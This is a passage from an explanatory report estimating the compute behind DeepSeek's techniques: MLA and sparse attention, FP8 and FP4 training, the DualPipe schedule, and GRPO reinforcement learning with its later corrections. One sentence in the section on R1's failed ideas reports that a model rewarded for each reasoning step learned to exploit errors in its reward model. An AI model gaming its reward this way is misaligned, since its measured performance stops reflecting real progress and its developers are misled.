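Other researchers have since compared MLA and GQA directly, with mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained models with 2.9 billion parameters on 98.3 billion tokens. MLA reached a perplexity of 13.727, compared with 14.139 for GQA, and answered 58.75 percent of common-sense questions correctly, compared with 57.89 percent. By the counting rule, training each model took about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost less than $3,000 at V3's efficiency. Researchers can therefore make a useful comparison of attention designs with about a hundredth of the compute that DeepSeek used, although it doesn't establish whether the result holds for large models.

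*Grouped Value Attention* (2026) instead reports a slightly higher average benchmark score for GQA (44.36) than for MLA (43.88). Differences this small could easily come from chance or the choice of training settings.

The settings mattered for GLM-5, a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Its developers trained it with Muon, a newer method for calculating how much to change each parameter. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that with Muon, MLA with V3's cache of 576 numbers per layer performed worse than GQA with eight groups, which stores 2,048. The developers closed the gap by letting Muon adjust the weights of different heads at different scales. They also found that they could cut the number of heads by a third without losing performance if they made each head larger.

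Raschka reports hearing from colleagues that MLA works well only above a certain size, and that GQA is better, or at least easier to tune, for models below about 100 billion parameters. Consistent with this view, the Indian company Sarvam used GQA in its 30-billion-parameter model and MLA in its 105-billion-parameter one. But MLA's good result at 2.9 billion parameters suggests that size is not a strict requirement, and that difficulty of tuning may be the better explanation. Several developers have used MLA in large models, including Kimi K2 and Mistral Large 3.

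MLA has a clearer weakness when a service splits each attention layer across several chips. With GQA, eight groups can be divided among four chips, so each chip stores two groups, or 512 numbers per token. MLA has only one latent vector, and every head needs all of it, so each chip has to store the full 576 numbers, and MLA loses its memory advantage over GQA. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) makes this comparison and proposes using two latent vectors of half the length, each serving half of the heads. Liu and colleagues instead divide the latent vector into four parts. Their version generates text 2.8 times as fast as MLA and has a slightly lower perplexity, 13.672.

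### Sparse attention in V3.2 and V4

MLA makes the entry for each token smaller, but the model still reads the entry for every earlier token. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the total attention work. DeepSeek addressed this in V3.2 with sparse attention, which selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one and ignores the rest. At 128,000 tokens, that is less than 2 percent of the entries.

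A small added component, the indexer, makes the selection. It gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(0, qⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over the indexer's heads. Each head has its own short query and weight, and all the heads share one key per token. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but it has few heads and can use 8-bit arithmetic, so each comparison takes much less compute than in full attention. The main attention then runs MLA on only the selected latent vectors.

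DeepSeek made V3.2 by further training V3.1-Terminus, an updated version of V3, and added the indexer in two stages. In the first, the engineers froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps, on 2.1 billion tokens, to predict where full attention would put its weight. In the second, they switched on the selection and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps, on 943.7 billion tokens, so that it could adapt.

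The second stage took at least 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP by the counting rule, which omits attention work. At V3's efficiency, that is about 170,000 GPU-hours, or $340,000. This one conversion used more compute than Barnett's estimate for all the MLA experiments. DeepSeek released the resulting model, so the conversion was also part of making a product.

To check whether sparse attention hurt performance, DeepSeek compared the experimental version of V3.2, which uses it, with V3.1-Terminus. The two performed similarly on standard benchmarks and on ChatbotArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts, the sparse model scored four points higher. The comparison is fairly clean because both models had the same post-training strategy, but the sparse model had also received an extra 944 billion tokens of training, which may have hidden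 a small loss from the change in attention.

V4 goes further by merging the entries of neighboring tokens. Its layers alternate between two methods. Compressed sparse attention merges every 4 tokens into one entry and then selects among the entries with an indexer, as in V3.2. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the entries, according to Hugging Face's overview, *DeepSeek-V4*. On average, a layer keeps about one entry for every eight tokens. Both methods also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most and because a token could not otherwise attend to the others in its own unfinished block.

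V4 also stores each entry more compactly, using a single vector as both key and value and 8 bits instead of 16 for most of its numbers. DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that, for a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10 percent of V3.2's cache and 27 percent of its operations per new token. V4-Flash needs 7 percent of the cache and 10 percent of the operations. The V4 models need about 2 percent of the cache required by a common form of GQA with eight groups.

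DeepSeek's account of V4 has no section on ablations, unlike its report on V3. The benchmark comparison with V3.2 does not isolate how much the compression in the new attention reduces quality, because V4 also has different training data, a different optimizer (Muon) and new connections between layers. V4's good scores show that the new attention is compatible with a strong model, but they give no basis for estimating how much compute DeepSeek spent on testing it.

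## Training in 8-bit precision and its test runs

FP8 training makes a model's arithmetic less precise but keeps its design, unlike mixture-of-experts and MLA, which change what the model computes. The H800 can perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers take up half the memory and network capacity.

### How 8-bit numbers fail

A chip stores these numbers in a form of scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, several for the exponent, and the rest for the digits, or mantissa. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. E4M3, the 8-bit format that V3 uses, has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. Its largest value is 448, its smallest positive value is about 0.002, and the next value after 1 is 1.125. Another 8-bit format, E5M2, reaches 57,344 but has one fewer mantissa bit.

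A number above 448 overflows, and the program must reduce it or treat it as an error. A number far below 0.002 underflows to zero. Most numbers in between round to the nearest available value, which can be up to 6 percent away. One such error does little harm, but a layer adds thousands of products together. The errors can accumulate until training diverges, meaning the loss rises sharply and does not recover.

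In a large cluster, each chip calculates gradients (the corrections to the model's parameters) from its own share of the text, and the cluster then averages them. *FP8-LM* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that dividing each 8-bit gradient by the number of chips before adding them can cause underflow, while adding first can cause overflow.

The standard remedy is scaling. Before converting a tensor (a table of numbers, such as a layer's weights), the program multiplies every value by a factor that brings the largest to 448, and it reverses the scaling after the calculation. This works badly when one value is much larger than the rest. SwiGLU, an activation function used in many current models, produces such outliers. *PowLU* (2026) reports that SwiGLU's output approaches the square of its input, so an input of 30 can produce an output near 900.

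Suppose a tensor contains the four small values below and one outlier of 896. The scaling factor is 448 ÷ 896, or 0.5. The format's values near zero are 0.00195 apart, so once the scaling is reversed, the small values can only be multiples of 0.0039. If the small values have their own scaling factor instead, it is 448 ÷ 0.007, or 64,000, which moves them to a range where the format represents them more precisely.

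| Original value | Result with the outlier's factor | Result with a separate factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 | 0 | 0.001625 |
| 0.003 | 0.0039 | 0.003 |
| 0.005 | 0.0039 | 0.005 |
| 0.007 | 0.0078 | 0.007 |

With the shared factor, one value disappears and two others become identical. The example is extreme because the outlier is 128,000 times the largest of the small values. The exponent bits can handle a ratio of about 28,000 without extra rounding error. But larger ratios do occur, and *TWEO* (2025) reports that standard FP8 training collapsed at every model size tested, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

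### V3's recipe

DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor. For activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers, a group is a tile of 128 consecutive numbers from one token's vector. A vector of 7,168 numbers in V3 has 56 tiles, and an outlier can reduce the precision of only the other 127 numbers in its tile. For weights, a group is a block of 128 by 128 numbers. The program calculates each factor from the current values, whereas some earlier systems estimated it from previous training steps.

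Small groups also let DeepSeek use the more precise E4M3 format throughout. Earlier systems generally used E5M2 for the backward pass, where values vary more widely. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) found no earlier FP8 training method with groups as small as 128, or with E4M3 in the backward pass. The paper takes DeepSeek's need for custom code as a sign that existing methods were not stable enough to save money.

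Addition also introduces errors, which scaling does not fix. The H800's matrix-multiplication units keep only about 14 bits of a running total in FP8 mode, so as the total grows, they cut off the last digits of each new product. When DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices, summing 4,096 products for each entry, the largest error was nearly 2 percent. V3's training program therefore moves the partial sum to the chip's general-purpose units after every 128 products. These units apply the scaling factors and add the result to a 32-bit total while other threads continue multiplying, so the chip loses little time.

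Several parts of the model stay in higher precision, either because they are sensitive to errors or because converting them would save little.

| Format | Where V3's training uses it |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | Matrix multiplications in linear layers, forward and backward; most activations saved for the backward pass; vectors sent to experts |
| 12-bit | Saved inputs to the linear layer that follows attention |
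| 16-bit | Experts' outputs on their way back; the optimizer's running averages of past gradients |
| 16- or 32-bit | Token embeddings, output layer, router, normalization and the attention calculation itself |
| 32-bit | Master copy of the weights; accumulated gradients |

The master copy is necessary because each training step changes a weight only slightly, by roughly 0.0002 at V3's highest learning rate. An 8-bit weight of 1 cannot move to 1.0002, so it would never change. The 32-bit copy accumulates these small changes, and the program makes 8-bit versions of it for the multiplications.

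### Testing FP8 against BF16

DeepSeek trained two pairs of mixture-of-experts models, using FP8 for one model in each pair and BF16 for the other. The smaller models each had about 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The larger ones each had about 230 billion parameters and trained on roughly 0.9 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with BF16 in both pairs.

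The report does not give these models' active parameter counts, but V3's other test models of the same sizes had 2.4 and 20.9 billion. The totals below come from applying the counting rule to those figures. The last run tested a simpler scaling method.

| Test | Runs | Tokens per run | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion parameters, FP8 and BF16 | 2 | 1.33 trillion | 3.8 × 10²² |
| 230 billion parameters, FP8 and BF16 | 2 | 0.9 trillion | 2.26 × 10²³ |
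| 16 billion parameters, coarser scaling | 1 | 0.3 trillion | 0.4 × 10²² |
| Total | 5 | | 2.7 × 10²³ |

Together, the test runs used about 8 percent of V3's pre-training compute. At V3's efficiency, they would take 218,000 H800 GPU-hours and cost $435,000, although the BF16 runs must have been slower. The larger pair of runs accounts for 84 percent of the total. DeepSeek may have reused some BF16 models as baselines in its other V3 experiments. The smaller BF16 model matches the models in the load-balancing tests in size and training data, so adding up the totals for different methods could count the same run twice.

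DeepSeek considers a difference of 0.25 percent well within the normal variation between training runs. But its improved load balancing lowered the loss of its 1-billion-parameter models by only 0.22 percent, so FP8 could in principle cancel a gain of that size. The comparison also covers only loss, not benchmark scores. V3's training had no irrecoverable loss spikes over 14.8 trillion tokens, which is strong evidence that the method is stable, but no BF16 version of V3 exists to show whether FP8 made the model slightly worse.

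The fifth run shows why the tests had to be long. V3's program groups activations into sets of 128 numbers from one token for the forward pass, then regroups them for the backward pass so that each set holds the number at the same position in 128 tokens. Using square blocks for everything would avoid this regrouping. DeepSeek tried square blocks in the calculation that passes gradients back through the layers, and a 16-billion-parameter model diverged in a run of about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects that gradients vary too much from token to token for a block to share one scaling factor.

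*Apertus* (2025) reports a similar experience with the 8-billion-parameter version of its open language model. Training switched to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens, using one scaling factor per tensor. It became 26 percent faster, and the loss immediately rose by only about 0.01. After 300 billion more tokens, the loss had risen much further, and training went back to BF16. A 100-billion-token test, the length of DeepSeek's smallest mixture-of-experts runs, would have missed this failure.

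Barnett's catalogue of research compute omits DeepSeek's FP8 experiments but includes *FP8-LM*, a Microsoft project that trained models with 8-bit gradients and partly 8-bit optimizer data, at 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP. It also lists two smaller papers on 8-bit arithmetic, at 7 × 10²¹ FLOP combined. DeepSeek names all three as inspirations, so they belong in an estimate of the compute the whole field used to develop the method, but not in an estimate of DeepSeek's own compute. Replacing *FP8-LM* with DeepSeek's own runs raises the figure for FP8 by 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, to two and a half times the catalogue's entry. Counting both *FP8-LM* and DeepSeek's runs gives 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

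### The gain in speed

In theory, FP8 doubles the speed of the matrix multiplications. The gain for a whole training run is smaller, because the chips also do other calculations, move data and wait for one another. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports that FP8 cut training time by 7 to 22 percent for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The gain was much larger for Peng and colleagues, whose 175-billion-parameter dense model trained 75 percent faster than with a standard BF16 system.

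DeepSeek has not published a BF16 training speed for V3, but the utilization figures allow a rough estimate. The arithmetic in pre-training would take 17 percent of the actual training time at the chip's peak 8-bit speed and 35 percent at its peak 16-bit speed. Training in BF16 would therefore have taken about 17 percent longer if the multiplications ran at peak speed in both formats, or 29 percent longer if they ran at 60 percent of peak in both.

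On that estimate, FP8 saved between $0.9 million and $1.5 million in V3's pre-training, or two to three and a half times the cost of the published tests. The true saving could be lower where communication already limited training speed, or higher because FP8 also reduced memory use and network traffic.

Even with FP8, each chip did far less arithmetic than it theoretically could have done in BF16. Epoch AI attributes this low utilization mainly to the traffic between chips that mixture-of-experts requires. It estimated that just delivering vectors to experts would take 11 days, assuming 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek sent the vectors in 8 bits, which reduces the estimate to less than 6 days, but it still sent the experts' outputs back in 16 bits.

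### Communication and the DualPipe schedule

DeepSeek found that V3's communication between experts on different servers would take about as long as the computation. If chips had alternated between the two, they would have computed only about half the time. DeepSeek solved this with DualPipe, a schedule that lets a chip work on one batch of text while the network moves data for another.

DualPipe is a form of pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of chips a different part of the model's layers, called a stage. V3's training used 16 stages. Small batches move through the stages in order for the forward pass and in reverse for the backward pass. In a simple pipeline, the last stages are idle at the start of a training step until the first batch reaches them. This idle time is called a bubble.

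DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends of the pipeline, which shortens the bubble. Each chip then usually has one batch moving forward and another moving backward. While the chip calculates attention for one batch, the network can deliver the other's token vectors to the experts. This requires the cluster to store two copies of the model's parameters and each chip to use 20 of its 132 processing units for communication. In measurements by Zhao and colleagues, the bubble still took up 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second training step.

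Such a schedule changes when each calculation happens but not the result, so engineers can test it in a few training steps. A full training step for V3 processes 63 million tokens (15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens) and takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A hundred steps would take 33 minutes and cost about $2,300 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. But the test would occupy all 2,048 chips, worth about $61 million.

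One complete copy of V3's setup needed 1,024 chips, because each of its 16 stages spread its experts over 64, so a smaller cluster could not have reproduced it. Engineers can still develop the components separately. Zhao and colleagues tested the communication code for experts on 16 to 128 chips, but they used the whole cluster to compare two network layouts. The layouts trained V3 at nearly identical speeds, 272.8 and 272.5 billion tokens a day.

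Nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue used negligible total compute. Most of these are ways of dividing work among chips, and they needed very different amounts of hardware. One 2021 method of combining several kinds of parallelism used the equivalent of about 1,500 A100s, while Zero Bubble, the pipeline schedule that DualPipe's split backward pass comes from, used the equivalent of 16. A small laboratory can therefore invent a good schedule, but it needs access to thousands of chips to confirm that the schedule works at that scale.

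Training in FP8 changes the result of nearly every multiplication, so researchers must train models for a long time to see whether the errors matter. They can use fewer chips if they are willing to wait longer.

DeepSeek later refined its overlap of communication and computation for V4 by dividing the experts into small groups called waves, so chips can start computing as soon as the first wave's data arrives. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the combined program, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

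### From 8 bits to 4

V4 stores the weights of its routed experts in a 4-bit format, FP4, which can represent only 15 values before scaling. V4's indexer, which selects the earlier tokens for attention, also compares queries and keys in FP4. DeepSeek introduced the format during post-training, through quantization-aware training. It rounded the 32-bit master weights to 4 bits, then converted them to FP8 for the calculation, so the model learned to work with the rounded weights. The conversion to FP8 loses no information, and DeepSeek could reuse its FP8 training code without changes.

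FP4 mainly reduces memory use and speeds up inference. On existing chips, multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations has the same peak speed as multiplying two 8-bit numbers, although DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could make it a third more efficient. FP4 therefore does not explain V4's pre-training cost.

Other developers have used 4-bit arithmetic in pre-training itself. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with its own 4-bit format, keeping some layers in higher precision. The model's loss and benchmark scores stayed close to those of an FP8 version. By the counting rule, the 4-bit run alone took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 2.7 times the total for DeepSeek's FP8 tests.

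The speed gains so far are modest. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training in Nvidia's format was about 20 percent faster than in BF16, similar to other teams' gains from 8-bit training. The developers used the format for the first 4.5 trillion tokens, then switched to BF16. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares recipes for the format in medium-sized models, but cautions that its conclusions may not hold for larger production runs.

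Another approach is to prevent outliers, which would make elaborate scaling unnecessary. *TWEO* suppresses extreme activations and achieves stable FP8 training with a single scaling factor per tensor. *PowLU* replaces SwiGLU with a function that grows more slowly and tests it in models with up to 124 billion parameters. The Apertus team later made FP8 training more stable by changing where the model normalizes its activations. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) notes that matrix multiplication is slower with scaling factors for separate blocks than with one factor per tensor, so a model without outliers could be both faster and simpler to train.

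## GRPO and the cost of reinforcement learning

The fourth innovation, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), reduces the computing resources needed for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek introduced it in February 2024 to make a small model better at mathematics and used it a year later to train R1.

### From PPO to GRPO

During reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores each of the model's answers, and this score is called the reward. Training then makes the tokens of good answers more likely and those of bad answers less likely. This method suits fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer without a worked solution.

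The reward alone is a poor basis for updating the model, because a correct answer to an easy question is little reason to change it. Training programs therefore use the advantage, which measures how far an answer's reward is above or below the expected reward. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became a standard method for language models. PPO typically trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from each point in the answer. The critic is usually about as large as the model, so it takes up a lot of memory and computing time. The reward is also difficult to predict because it usually comes only at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that a model reasoning at length may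 later revise or contradict what it wrote, which makes the reward even harder to predict from a partial answer.

GRPO needs no critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and their average reward serves as the expected reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, define the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers in the group. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets two answers right, for rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

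The training program then adjusts the model to increase the following quantity, averaged over many questions:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β Dᵢₜ }

G is the number of answers in the group, and Lᵢ is the number of tokens in answer i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability the model now gives to token t, divided by the probability it gave when it generated the answer. The clip function, which PPO also uses, keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, for example, making a token in a correct answer more than 20 percent likelier does not raise the objective any further, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model.

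The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the model:

D = x − log x − 1

where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. D is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The counting rule gives a rough estimate of the saving. For each parameter and token, writing an answer takes 2 operations, scoring it with a reward model of the same size takes 2, running the reference model takes 2, and training takes 6, for a total of 12. PPO's critic, if equally large, would add about 8 more, 2 for its predictions and 6 for its training. GRPO therefore needs about 40 percent less arithmetic than PPO for the same amount of text, and it saves the memory the critic would occupy.

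GRPO's results are not clearly better than well-tuned PPO's. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two on competition mathematics, using a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly matched it when DeepSeek changed the setting so that PPO relied less on the critic's predictions. GRPO's main benefits are that it needs less compute and less tuning.

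### The DeepSeekMath experiment

Shao and colleagues tested GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had already trained on worked solutions. They used about 144,000 questions and had the model write 64 answers to each, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. A reward model they had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base scored the answers.

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
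| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The training questions came only from material related to the two English benchmarks, so the gains on the Chinese benchmarks suggest the improvement was general. But when the model answered each question many times, training improved the accuracy of its most common answer without raising the chance that at least one answer was correct. Shao and colleagues conclude that the model got better at choosing answers it could already produce and that its underlying ability probably did not improve.

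One pass through the questions produces 9.2 million answers, or at most 9.4 billion tokens. At 12 operations per parameter per token, that takes up to 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, half for training and half for writing and scoring the answers. At V3's pre-training efficiency, the run would take about 640 H800 GPU-hours and cost $1,300.

The paper also compares training methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. GRPO did better than training the model on its own correct answers, and it worked better still with a reward for each step of the reasoning. The researchers also ran two rounds of GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, updating the reward model in between. If each of these runs went through the questions once, all the reinforcement learning in the paper took less than 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is at most 3 percent of the compute for the published tests of any of the other three innovations.

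Preparing the model took far more compute. Shao and colleagues continued pre-training a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 500 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and code.

| Work in the DeepSeekMath paper | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Main GRPO run | Up to 0.8 × 10²¹ |
| All reinforcement learning, including the main run | Less than 4 × 10²¹ |
| Continued pre-training of the 7-billion-parameter model | 21 × 10²¹ |
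| Test runs comparing pre-training data | 23 × 10²¹ |

The data tests compared collections of mathematical text and examined whether training on code first helps with mathematics. They used more compute than the continued pre-training, but that compute was not needed to find GRPO. A laboratory that already had a good 7-billion-parameter model could have skipped both the tests and the continued pre-training.

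### What R1's $294,000 paid for

By the time DeepSeek applied GRPO to V3, OpenAI's o1 had shown that training a model to reason at length works. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training V3's base model, V3-Base, with reinforcement learning alone. A program, rather than a reward model, checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the response had the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

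R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore made R1 from the same base model in several stages, alternating between training on example answers and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 of the examples partway through, most of them generated by an intermediate version of R1.

*DeepSeek-R1*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025 after an earlier release in January, gives the cost of each part in its supplement.

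| Part | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. A Reuters story carried by CTV News mentions only the 80 hours, which leaves out more than two-thirds of the combined GPU time. R1 also depended on R1-Zero, because DeepSeek used R1-Zero's answers to prepare R1's first training examples.

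The GPU-hours are a better measure of this work than the number of operations. Each step of R1-Zero's training used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 5.3 million answers over the whole run. DeepSeek reports that the finished R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens on problems from 2024 mathematics contests. If R1-Zero's answers were about that long during training, the run took roughly 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. At V3's pre-training efficiency, that would need only 14,000 GPU-hours, a seventh of the actual time.

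Much of the difference probably comes from generating the answers, which leaves much of a chip's computing power idle and may force the program to wait for the longest answers to finish. If the reinforcement learning in *DeepSeekMath* was equally inefficient, all of it would still have cost less than $50,000.

### The work outside R1's cost table

The largest omission from the $294,000 figure is the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that V3 cost about $6 million more. Together, the reported runs for V3 and R1 took 2.9 million GPU-hours and cost $5.87 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. Someone who already had V3-Base could repeat R1's training for $294,000, but the result depended heavily on starting from a strong model.

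The table also leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100 chips. The promising results gave the team the confidence to use the full-size model. According to CTV News, DeepSeek had not previously acknowledged owning A100s. The supplement does not give the number of A100s used or how long DeepSeek used them.

DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on a dense 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method began to work well with a dense 32-billion-parameter model and with mixture-of-experts models of 230 and 671 billion parameters. Size was not the only factor. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model with specialized mathematical training reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 after reinforcement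 learning, compared with 7.9 percent for a version with ordinary post-training.

Two other ideas failed. One was to reward each reasoning step, which had helped in *DeepSeekMath*. At larger scale, the team found it hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct, and the model learned to exploit errors in the reward model. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs to explore many possible continuations. Text offers far more continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a network that judged them well enough to keep improving the model.

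The supplement gives no compute figures for these failures, but it has enough detail for a rough cost estimate of one successful experiment outside the table. To test whether a smaller model could learn to reason without distillation from R1, DeepSeek trained a dense 32-billion-parameter model for more than 10,000 steps, with the same number of answers per step as R1-Zero. Such a model needs 86 percent as much arithmetic per token as V3. If answer length and efficiency were similar to R1-Zero's, the experiment would have cost about $170,000, more than half the reported total for R1. The actual cost may have been lower, because a smaller model is easier to run and its answers may have been shorter.

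### Corrections to GRPO

Researchers soon found that parts of GRPO's formula have side effects. One comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight answers, with and without the division.

| Correct answers | Correct, divided | Wrong, divided | Correct, undivided | Wrong, undivided |
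|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls this a difficulty bias because very easy and very hard questions get larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the rarer result in each group, but not of the group as a whole. The absolute values of the eight divided advantages add up to 5.3 when one answer is correct and 8 when four are. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4. Evenly split questions therefore have more influence either way, but the division reduces their relative lead.

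The effect is stronger in large groups. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, when only one answer is correct, the division multiplies the advantages by nearly 3 in a group of 8 and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds on a finding that, for large groups and ignoring clipping, GRPO increases 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. Raising p by one percentage point therefore counts about five times as much when p is 1 percent as when it is 50 percent. Whether this is a fault depends on how much the developer wants the model to concentrate on hard questions.

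Dividing by the length of each answer has another side effect. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a 100-token one gets, so the model can reduce this penalty by making wrong answers longer. A revised method, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions.

If the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. DAPO, another variant, replaces such questions with new ones until the batch is full. But leaving out these groups distorts the estimate of the expected reward. Suppose the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time. Any group of eight that contains a correct answer has an average reward of at least 0.125, so the correct answer's advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, is at most 0.875, when it should be 0.99. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the division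 changes the size of this bias but does not remove it.

DeepSeek has revised GRPO too. The version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* no longer divides by the standard deviation, but it still divides by answer length. It also corrects the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The original formula treated the answers as if the current model had written them, but they came from a slightly older version. This could produce very large, noisy updates for tokens to which the current model gave a much lower probability than the reference model did.

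Another change fixes a problem specific to mixture-of-experts models. The software that generates the answers differs from the software that trains the model, so the two may send the same token to different experts. DeepSeek now records which experts process each token during generation and uses the same ones in training, which it found crucial for stability.

### The growing cost of using the method

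DeepSeek has spent a growing share of its compute on post-training. The V3.2 GPU-hours figure in the table assumes that the stated share is relative to V3's original pre-training.

| Model | Post-training GPU-hours | Share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1, including R1-Zero | 147,000 | 5.5% |
| V3.2 | More than 266,000 | More than 10% |

For V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, and used their answers to train the final model. It then trained that model further with thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. At $2 per GPU-hour, the post-training would cost more than $530,000, at least ten times the highest estimate for the reinforcement learning in *DeepSeekMath*. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that performance kept improving as the budget grew and suggests that a larger budget would improve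 it further.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI also expanded this kind of training, increasing its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. The study, done mainly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips to find out how performance depends on compute. That is 2.7 times as many hours as DeepSeek reported for R1, on much faster chips.

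The researchers found that the success rate on new problems from the same collection follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the rate approaches, and C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has achieved half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 2, doubling the compute from the midpoint raises the share of the gain achieved from 50 to 80 percent, and doubling it again raises the share to 94 percent. After that, more compute adds little unless the developer finds a method with a higher ceiling.

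The curve lets researchers predict the result of a long run from its early part. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its performance closely matched a forecast based on the first 50,000. The early part must be long enough, because some methods that did better with little compute had lower ceilings. Training on small batches of questions, for example, gave better results at first but worse results later. The team first compared methods in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, then tested the combined method in runs of 16,000.

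These tests also showed which changes to GRPO mattered. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all gave similar results. Calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision made a much larger difference, raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. The higher precision reduced small discrepancies between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model. Replacing the clipped objective with newer alternatives also raised the ceiling substantially, but the difference nearly disappeared once Khatri and colleagues had made their other improvements.

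## From published experiments to the whole research budget

DeepSeek's published test runs account for only part of its research compute, and the company has not disclosed the rest. Adding up the published runs gives a minimum for the total, and the number of chips DeepSeek had gives a maximum. Other AI companies' spending helps narrow the range because it shows how much research usually costs relative to final training runs.

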